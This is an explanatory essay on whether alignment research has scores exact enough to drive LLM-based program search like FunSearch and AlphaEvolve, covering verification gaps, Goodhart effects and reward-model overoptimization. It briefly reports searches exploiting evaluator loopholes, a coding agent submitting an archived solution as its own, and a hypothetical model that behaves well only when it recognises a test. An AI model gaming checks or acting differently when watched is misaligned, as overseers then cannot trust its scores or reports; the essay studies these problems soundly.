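# Which Alignment Research Scores Could Serve as Exact Automatic Evaluators

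## How a search driven by an automatic evaluator works

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores a candidate solution without human judgement. Programmers have paired evaluators with search procedures for decades. Around 2023, researchers began using large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to continue text and code, to propose the candidates. Two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, work this way, and both have found previously unknown mathematical objects. Whether the same method could advance alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, depends largely on whether that field has scores that can serve as evaluators.

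### The loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built FunSearch by pairing an ordinary LLM, with no extra training on their problems, with an evaluator. The user supplies an "evaluate" function, which scores candidates, and a first program, which can be trivial. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws two earlier programs from a database, with a preference for high scorers, and puts them into a prompt in order of score, followed by the header of a new, empty function.
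2. The LLM writes the body of that function.
3. Another machine runs the resulting program and passes the output to the evaluate function.
4. If the program crashed, overran its time or memory limit or produced something invalid, the system throws it away. Otherwise it stores the program with its score, and the program can turn up in later prompts.

The published results took on the order of a million LLM samples. A typical run used 15 copies of the sampler and 150 evaluators on CPUs, so most of the processes checked samples.

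FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations, or "islands", so that one mediocre idea doesn't take over the database. Every four hours it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each of them from a top program on a surviving island. Among programs with identical scores it favors the shorter ones, which proved useful because people could read what the search had found.

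The procedure doesn't rely on the LLM being right. Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, and DeepMind's announcement of *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes the evaluator as the part that "guards against hallucinations and incorrect ideas". A bad proposal wastes a little computing time and is then discarded. The proposer still affects how far the search gets, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured on a related construction problem where the best possible score is 3,003. Codey, the Google code model they normally used, reached the maximum in two of five runs. StarCoder, an openly available model, never reached it but still beat the previous record. When they replaced the LLM with random, hand-designed edits to the code, the search stalled at least 240 points short, even after more than 50 million programs. A weak proposer therefore finds less, but it cannot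 get a wrong answer past a correct evaluator. The evaluator itself has to be correct, because searches have exploited evaluator mistakes even in mathematics.

### Cap sets and the 512-point result

The best-known FunSearch result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct points sum to zero in every coordinate. The sums are taken modulo 3, so 2 + 1 gives 0. Geometrically, no three points of a cap set lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The open problem is how large a cap set can be.

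In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) form a cap set. Four points contain only four triples, so a reader can check them all:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0), so the set qualifies. Adding (2,2) would disqualify it, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Adding any of the other four unused points would also create three points that sum to (0,0).

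A computer does the same check faster. Any two grid points have exactly one third point that brings their sum to zero, so the program computes that point for each pair and looks for it in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, so the check takes very little computation. Finding a large cap set is the hard part. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025), a later LLM-driven search on the same problem, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10^779.

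FunSearch's evaluate function for this problem tests whether the candidate is a cap set and, if it is, returns the number of points. An invalid set gets no score. The LLM writes a function called "priority" rather than the set itself. This function takes a single grid point and returns a number that determines how early the point is considered. Fixed code from the researchers, which they call the skeleton, goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that completes no line with two points already in the set. The LLM's code controls only the order, so as long as it runs in a sandbox, as it did here, the worst it can do is produce a small cap set.

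The starting priority function returns 0 for every point. If the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, it picks exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. In two dimensions that is the four-point set from the hand check, and in eight dimensions it has 2^8 = 256 points. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives 2^n as the easy lower bound in n dimensions. The search had to get from 256 points to more than 496, the size of the largest set mathematicians had found in dimension 8.

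In dimension 8, FunSearch found a record cap set of size 512, though only 4 of 140 separate runs reached that size. In dimensions 3 to 7 it only matched the best known sizes (9, 20, 45, 112 and 236). The 136 unsuccessful runs don't weaken the result, because anyone can check the set itself. The set proves that the maximum in dimension 8 is at least 512. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, so a set of 513 may well exist.

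The winning program was also short enough to study. Its priorities depended on whether a point had equal entries at mirrored positions, and the team used that pattern to write the set down explicitly as four batches of 128 points. They also used FunSearch to study the growth rate of cap sets, the constant C such that the maximum size grows roughly like C^n. FunSearch looked for "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers spotted a symmetry in one of the programs it found and restricted the search to symmetric recipes, with the evaluator still scoring the results. This raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, against a proven upper bound of 2.756.

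*X-evolve* has since raised the growth-rate record to 2.2203, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) claims a bound above 2.229. The 512-point set is still the largest known in dimension 8, according to a table Holden compiled in November 2026 for *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026). Holden's own record in dimension 9, a cap set of 1,104 points, contains two copies of the 512-point set up to a change of coordinates. He confirmed the match by running FunSearch's published rule on all 6,561 grid points, so he could build on the result without trusting FunSearch or the model inside it.

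FunSearch had a less clean score when the same team applied it to online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a rule must put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. The evaluator counted the bins that a rule used on a batch of generated problems. That count is correct for the batch, but a user wants a rule that works on future problems, so after the search the team tested the resulting rule on four standard benchmark sets. The rule beat the usual "best fit" rule on all four. On the set with the largest problems, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 4.94% for best fit.

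Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their method, FunSearch, suits problems that meet three conditions. The evaluator must be efficient, the researchers must be able to supply a program skeleton with one part left open, and the score must show degrees of improvement instead of a bare pass or fail. They place proof search outside FunSearch's scope because of the last condition. A computer can check a formal proof very reliably, but it is unclear how to score an attempt that is merely closer to a proof. In the cap set problem, a set of 480 points scores higher than one of 450, so the search can improve gradually.

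### What AlphaEvolve added

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the loop and loosened most of the limits around it.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What evolves | one Python function, 10 to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines, any language |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
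| Scores | one | several at once |
| LLM samples | millions | thousands |
| Models | small; larger ones gave no benefit | frontier models; better ones help |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, their results, background material |

The LLM now returns edits, each pairing a passage of existing code with its replacement, and the evaluate function returns a list of named numbers for the system to maximise. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often improves the one the user cares about. They suspect this is because programs that excel on different measures have different structures, which gives the LLM more varied examples to work from. To save computing time, users can order tests by difficulty, so that a candidate reaches the harder ones only after doing well on the easier ones. Novikov and colleagues still consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of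 computing on a single candidate.

In mathematics, the evolved program is often itself a search procedure. It might be given 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study with the same system, mostly used this mode because one compute-heavy LLM call then produces a large amount of search that needs little compute.

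Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Its most cited result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. The candidate algorithms came from numerical optimization, which yields values like 0.4998, so the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the algorithm was exact.

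AlphaEvolve was also used on problems further from mathematics, including finding a rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A simulator running on historical data scored the candidate rules. The team tested the winning rule on recent data that the search had not used, then deployed it and measured its effect on the real machines, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of computing resources that would otherwise have sat idle. AlphaEvolve can also use an LLM to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. This is less safe than the original arrangement because someone has to trust the LLM's scores.

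The AlphaEvolve paper describes the need for an automated metric as the system's main limitation, because it rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. In the natural sciences, for example, researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments. The other parts of such a system are now easy to get. OpenEvolve is an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) adapts it to another problem with an exact test, finding matrices with many ones and no forbidden pattern among them. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in July that AlphaEvolve was generally available on Google Cloud. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among its applications but doesn't describe the score that the search maximised.

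### The same loop over alignment ideas

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, including in situations the developers did not foresee. Researchers change how models train, examine their internal activity for signs of what they are computing, test them for deception or willingness to help with harmful requests, and work out how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Running the loop on this work would mean writing each idea as a program, such as a training recipe or a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The evaluator would apply the program to a model and return a number, and the best programs would seed the next proposals. This is technically possible. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a training pipeline for an image classifier, scored partly by its accuracy, and researchers have already run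 comparable searches on a few alignment problems. But while the evaluate function for cap sets counts exactly what a mathematician looking for a large one wants, a developer has no function that counts how often a model deceives its users. She can count false answers on a list of test questions, but thousands of rounds of selection may well lower that count whether or not the model becomes more honest with its users.

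## What makes a check exact

The developer's count of false answers can mislead her in three ways. Her grading code may mark a true answer as false. Her list has a few thousand questions, and users will ask others. And a false answer may be an honest mistake, so the count would not measure deception even if it covered every possible question.

Each of these separates the score from the target, which is what the researcher actually wants, as opposed to what the program measures:

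- The calculation gap is the difference between the quantity as defined and the number the code returns.
- The sampling gap is the difference between the score on the cases tested and its value over all the cases that matter.
- The meaning gap is the difference between the measured quantity, even if known perfectly, and the target.

When the target is itself a number, the three gaps add up to the total error. Write s for the number the code returns, m for the correct value on the tested cases, M for the value over all the cases that matter, and t for the target. Then

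s − t = (s − m) + (m − M) + (M − t).

An evaluator is an exact check if all three terms are zero for every candidate a search could submit. It isn't enough for them to be zero for typical candidates, or to cancel out for one candidate, because a search produces many strange ones. If any term is nonzero for some candidate, the evaluator returns a proxy score, which can differ from the target.

Cap-set size has no gaps. FunSearch's evaluate function works with whole numbers and does no rounding, so the calculation gap is zero unless the code has a bug. The pair-by-pair test covers every triple of points in the set, so nobody has to choose which triples to test. The size is also the exact quantity the open problem is about.

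### Bin packing and the cases that matter

In online bin packing, FunSearch's evaluator counts the bins correctly, and a user who pays for bins wants fewer of them. The only gap is in sampling, because the evaluator scores only the problems used in the search.

FunSearch evolved one of its rules on 20 generated problems of 120 items each, with item sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains what that rule does. If some bin would have at most 7 units left after taking the item, the rule uses the tightest such bin. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one. It never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. Since no item is smaller than 20, a gap of 15, for example, could never be filled.

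Keeping bins open in this way helps only if enough items arrive later to fill them. On 1,000 random problems of 500 items, the rule gained an average of 2.0% over best fit, the standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. On problems with fewer than about 90 items, best fit did better on average. The search used only problems of 120 items, so its score could not have shown this.

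The rule did worse when the kind of problem changed as well as the length. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five LLM-evolved rules with five hand-written ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, and the FunSearch rule just described came second without winning any dataset outright. A second FunSearch rule, evolved on item sizes from a Weibull distribution (a family of curves that resembles the data in many real scheduling problems), used the most excess bins of all ten on every dataset. Yet Romera-Paredes and colleagues had found that, on fresh problems from its own distribution with 100,000 items, this rule came within 0.03% of a theoretical minimum, against 3.79% for best fit.

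I see no conflict between these results, since the rule is excellent on one distribution and poor elsewhere.

The size of a sampling gap therefore depends on which cases matter. The definition of the cap set problem specifies them, but in bin packing the user has to, and she may not know what next month's items will be.

### Leaky verifiers and rounding errors

Evaluators in pure mathematics have had gaps too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited loopholes in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models. Others came from verifiers that checked a condition at only finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many.

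Suppose, for example, that a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the code tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of those points but drops to −1 halfway between each pair. A mathematician would be unlikely to submit it in good faith, but a search can drift towards functions like it if going negative improves the score. This is a sampling gap inside the validity test of a single candidate, because the code never checks the points between the tested ones.

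Researchers tend to close such loopholes as they notice them. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes the evaluator as "immutable mathematics" because it fixes the test problems, the definition of a valid answer and the score. These stay fixed only within a run. Bérczi ran about ten separate experiments on each of three problems, partly to repair the scoring between them. A program could exploit the arbitrary labels on a graph's points, so the evaluators typically scrambled the labels several times and kept the worst score or something close to it. Bérczi offers the results as conjectures because even a repaired evaluator tested only a finite set of examples.

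Rounding is a more ordinary source of error, because computers store most fractions only approximately. It matters for results such as a new bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent. The work needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the exact value of ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The improvement is only 0.000162, so a reader may fairly ask whether rounding produced it.

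The evidence for the bound is a list of nearly 7 million numbers, which the team found by numerical optimization and then improved with AlphaEvolve. An earlier theorem guarantees that any list satisfying certain constraints proves the corresponding bound on ω, so the claim depends on whether the constraints hold exactly. The team checked this by rounding the solution to fractions and redoing the calculation in exact arithmetic. Logarithms can't usually be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction that makes the constraint slightly stricter, which means a solution that passes also satisfies the original constraint. For example, the main constraint requires a total to be at least 8 × log₂ 7. Since log₂ 7 is 2.80735..., using 2.8074 instead raises the required total slightly. When they announced the bound, Dupont and colleagues were still preparing to release the verification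 code and the solution, which outsiders need to repeat the check.

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, found a rounding error that changed an answer. They used LLMs to search for spacecraft controllers, each paired with a certificate, data that lets a program verify a guarantee about the controller, such as the number of time steps within which a spacecraft will dock. In one case, ordinary computer logarithms gave 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic gives 10,001. They rechecked every docking bound they had reported, and none changed. Their first audit of proofs in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics, accepted a proof of a false statement, and they have since fixed the audit.

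Calculation gaps in mathematics can usually be found and closed because the definition exists independently of the code, so anyone can write a second evaluator and compare. The candidate also stays the same between checks, so a search can use a fast, approximate score and save the slow, exact check for the few candidates worth keeping. Jain and colleagues did this for the problem of turning a spacecraft to a desired orientation. They searched with approximate arithmetic and rechecked the final designs exactly, and all 158 passed. The approximate score can do harm only by leading the search to worse designs, because the exact check determines whether a design is valid.

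### When a correct number measures the wrong thing

A score can be calculated exactly and still fail to reflect the property it stands in for. In some docking runs, Jain and colleagues had the search minimise a simplified stand-in for the guaranteed docking time. Two of the resulting designs had the same stand-in score, 8,594, but their guaranteed docking times were 59 and 2,896 steps.

The guarantees describe a simplified spacecraft. In one problem, a craft pursues a target that tries to escape, and the score is the distance from the target within which the craft is guaranteed to end up, so smaller is better. The equations treated time as one-second steps and left out how far thrust moves the craft within a step. Jain and colleagues then recalculated 12 designs with that effect included. The guaranteed distance grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six best designs, which lost their lead,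 and by 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. The first guarantees were correct for the equations as written, but choosing the equations is an engineering judgement, and Jain and colleagues note that Lean's proof checker "cannot check intent".

Whether a meaning gap exists also depends on what the researcher wants to learn. In an early pilot, a coding agent found an archived solution from a previous run and submitted it as its own. The check still tested the controller correctly, since the archived design was valid, but the score did not measure how well the agent could search, so the team excluded the run. With the archive hidden, a run from the same starting point produced a result 2.6 times worse.

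### What a witness can settle

We can settle some claims by checking a single example, called a witness. For instance, checking the 512 listed points settles the claim that a cap set of that size exists in dimension 8.

The claim that no cap set of 513 points exists in dimension 8, by contrast, covers every possible set of 513 points. Finding one such cap set would refute the claim, but a million failed attempts would not prove it. This is why *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding constructions rather than for proving bounds that hold for all of them. One of its problems is to find the largest constant C for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. Any single function can give an upper bound on C, so a search can lower that bound by finding better functions. Raising the lower bound takes an argument about all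 non-negative functions. Before the AlphaEvolve work, mathematicians knew only that C lies between 1.28 and 1.50992.

A program can settle a claim about all cases by checking each one if there are few enough, as the cap set test does with triples. Otherwise, the claim needs a proof. The AlphaEvolve team faced this problem with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction within a grid where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. The goal is to make the set as small as possible for every p. The evaluator scored each construction on many large primes, but infinitely many remain untested. For one three-dimensional construction, the team obtained a formula for the size, ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛, which holds for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. At p = 5, the set has 53 of the grid's 125 points.

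Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google DeepMind, derived proofs of such formulas, and the team compared the formulas with the actual sizes at several primes. The matches gave them "some confidence". For full certainty, they had AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, translate a proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

A theorem can also turn a claim about all cases into a search for one object that proves it. The bound on ω concerns matrices of every large size, but the earlier theorem lets a single list of numbers prove it. The certificates for pursuing spacecraft work similarly. A simulator can test only some of the target's escape strategies, but Jain and colleagues used the certificate to prove a theorem that covers every strategy within the target's thrust limit. Without such a theorem, no object the search found would settle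 the general claim.

### Why alignment often needs the harder kind of claim

A witness can prove the claim "this model can be made to do X". If X is "print this exact password", the witness is a prompt and the model's response, and a program can compare the response with the password. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so a careful record would include the random seed or the number of attempts. If X is "deceive the user", someone still has to judge whether the response counts as deception, so the meaning gap returns.

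The claim "this model never does X" covers every input the model could receive. If a large language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. That is too many to test, and passing some tests doesn't prove that the model would pass the rest. Researchers have proved claims about whole ranges of inputs for some neural networks, but the usual evidence for a large language model is a finite list of tests.

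Developers often need the second claim because they don't choose the inputs once a model is in use. Some users will look for prompts that make it fail, and others will put it in situations that nobody thought to test. If a single failure could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, good behavior in testing gives only limited reassurance.

A developer could use sampling to support a weaker claim about rates, such as "the model does X in fewer than one conversation in 1,000". If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failure, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that her test conversations are a random sample of the ones users will have, but people trying to break the model don't choose their inputs at random.

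Much useful alignment work only needs a witness, a single example that proves the claim. One failure is enough to show that a safety measure can fail, so a search for failures can be checked automatically, at least where a program can recognise the failure. A search for a training method that prevents every failure has no such check, because a model that passes all the tests may still fail on other inputs.

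Before a search relies on any alignment score, then, a researcher should be able to answer three questions:

1. What does the code compute, and would a second program written from the same definition return the same number?
2. Over which cases does it compute this, and are those all the cases that matter?
3. What does the number stand for, and could a candidate get a perfect score without giving the researcher what she wants?

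## What large search does to an imperfect score

Developers often knowingly use imperfect scores. Someone who compares five training recipes by counting false answers on a test may well pick a good one. A search over a million recipes also returns the one with the best score, but a recipe can reach the top because it is good, because errors in the score favor it, or both. As the search scores more candidates, the largest error in any candidate's favor is likely to grow.

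This is a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds by what causes the collapse.

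| Kind | What breaks the link | Alignment example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise | A recipe wins partly because the test happened to suit its model |
| Extremal | Selection reaches candidates unlike those for which the score was a good guide | Longer answers are usually better, so a search ends up with pages of padding |
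| Causal | Someone acts on a sign of the target without affecting the target | A developer trains a model to say "I'm not sure" because honest models say it more often |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals acts on the score | A model recognises tests and behaves well only during them |

Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects can arise from selection alone, while the causal kind requires an intervention and the adversarial kind requires a second agent. A search over training recipes could produce all four, because it selects among recipes and each recipe changes a model.

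Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" when the metric is inexact. It is also the easiest effect to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which means marking down high scores according to how noisy they are. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relationship between score and target changes sharply outside the observed range.

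### The best of many noisy scores

The size of the regressional effect can be calculated. Suppose every recipe in a search produces a model that answers 80% of questions truthfully, and the evaluator tests each model on 1,000 questions. Luck alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score should look like this:

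| Recipes scored | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 83.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 86.2% |

Searching a million recipes therefore produces an apparent gain of six points even when no recipe is better than any other. The middle column grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log n) for n recipes, but an automatic search can increase n very easily.

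In practice some recipes are better than others. Suppose the score equals the target plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the real share of a winner's apparent gain is then

Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 above the mean, of which 3.4 is real and 3.4 is error. The winner is still much better than a typical candidate, and searching longer still improves the target. The developer's mistake would be to believe the 6.9.

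The share of the winner's lead that is real can fall as a search continues. Later candidates often descend from the same few high scorers, so their true quality may vary less while the test stays just as noisy. If the recipes' true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, 14% of the winner's lead is real on a 1,000-question test, compared with 94% on a 100,000-question test.

Adding questions reduces only the sampling gap, not the meaning gap. For example, if the grading program counts a confident evasion as a true answer, a recipe that encourages evasion gets the same unearned credit on 100,000 questions as on 1,000.

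### When a few errors are very large

Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values more often than normal distributions do, because the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this difference can determine whether selection achieves anything.

They again assume that the score equals the target plus an independent error. They accept only candidates whose score passes a threshold and study how the average target among them changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the target has a sufficiently lighter one, this average approaches the population average. If the error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, it grows without bound.

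For example, suppose the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. Among a million candidates, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the second largest about 770. Differences of two or three points in the target hardly affect which candidate wins, so the winner's target value is close to a random draw. With ten candidates, the largest error is only about 4, and the target still has some influence.

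El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a worse outcome in a similar model. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the score and the target are negatively correlated among the top scores.

A percentage score can't have an infinite tail, so these theorems don't apply directly to most tests in alignment. But a rare loophole can do similar damage. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 gets a perfect score by reading the answer key. A search over 150 independent candidates has a 0.15% chance of finding such a candidate, while a search over a million will almost certainly find one and return it as the best result.

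Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which are networks that learn to score an LLM's responses from comparisons made by people or by another AI model. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on text from an ordinary chat model, but were ambiguous on random strings. A direct search for high-scoring strings found no scores large enough to cause the collapse in their theorem. They caution that they could not search all possible strings and that future reward models may differ.

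The reassuring half of the theory depends on the error being independent of the target, an assumption Kwa and colleagues think is often false. They describe a score with normally distributed errors that average zero but occur only for candidates within one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all the very high scorers are then mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because excellent candidates are much rarer. However high the threshold, the typical candidate above it is still within one standard deviation of average quality.

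### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the target responds to increasing optimization. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

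They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, an LLM writes n responses and the one that the proxy model scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, the LLM is gradually trained to write responses that the proxy scores highly.

To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original LLM's. Write d for its square root and R for the gain in gold reward over the original LLM. The curves that fitted best were

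- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both are fitted constants that depend on the proxy model and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n (natural log), which grows slowly with n.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at 1 with about 147 samples, fall to 0.66 by 60,000 samples, and reach zero at about 24 million, while the proxy score kept rising.

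Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so it took more optimization before the gold reward began to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger LLM started from a higher gold reward but overoptimized by about the same amount.

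Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold reward, because with such noise the gold reward would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects and mention answer length as an example they had seen in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

Later work has broadly confirmed the rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train an LLM on preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across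 methods and model sizes, and adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the part that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly, the effect of the amount of data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain cannot exceed

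σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the ceiling rises with √K, which agrees with the early part of the older curves. Once K passes the data term, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling and may lower the actual gain. For best-of-n, this suggests that the number of samples worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the data.

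They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.990 against 0.992 for √(log M). Under either curve, the peak rises slowly as data is added. With p = 1, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by about 37%.

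Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to the survey, better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a reward model harder to overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several earlier evaluations that separate a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons from the quality of the LLM trained against it. A developer who checks an LLM judge on a few hundred ordinary outputs has measured only its accuracy.

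Researchers could locate the peak in all these experiments because they had a gold score at every step. A developer searching for honest models has no such score, so she would see the proxy score rise without knowing whether she had passed the peak. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, and the curves don't measure how far its preferences differ from theirs.

### How repeated queries wear out a test set

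Even when a test measures the right thing, using it repeatedly in a search can make its scores unreliable. Testing many candidates adds little error, however, if they are all fixed in advance and scored on the same n randomly drawn cases. For k candidates, a standard bound puts the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε at no more than 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 cases, a researcher can be 95% confident that a single score is within 1.4 points of the truth, or that a million scores are all within 3.0 points.

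The bound fails when earlier scores influence later candidates, as they do in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Each score reveals a little about the particular test cases, and later candidates can combine that information. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, show how far this can go with an attack that uses no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k lists of random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions.
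2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the lists kept.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the vote should score about 61%, while the best single list should score only about 52.6%. On new questions, the vote is right half the time. Its false advantage on the test grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, so the test becomes nearly worthless once k approaches n.

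An LLM that builds on earlier high scorers combines their advantages less efficiently, but the effect is in the same direction. A held-out test avoids the problem if the researcher uses it only once, after the search. If she changes the search in response to a disappointing result and tests again, the held-out test also starts to become less reliable.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by that margin only so many times, so the participant learns little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses. No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2).

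The Ladder's guarantee is loose for small tests. For a million submissions and 10,000 questions, with the best choice of margin, the theorem bounds the error at about 19 percentage points with 95% confidence. With a million questions, the bound is about 4 points. The Ladder did much better than its worst case in a simulated attack, and a replay of 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition showed little overfitting even with the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder paper suggests that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already using something like the Ladder.

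*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so parallel searches should share one published best score. The Ladder also hides small improvements, which FunSearch depends on seeing.

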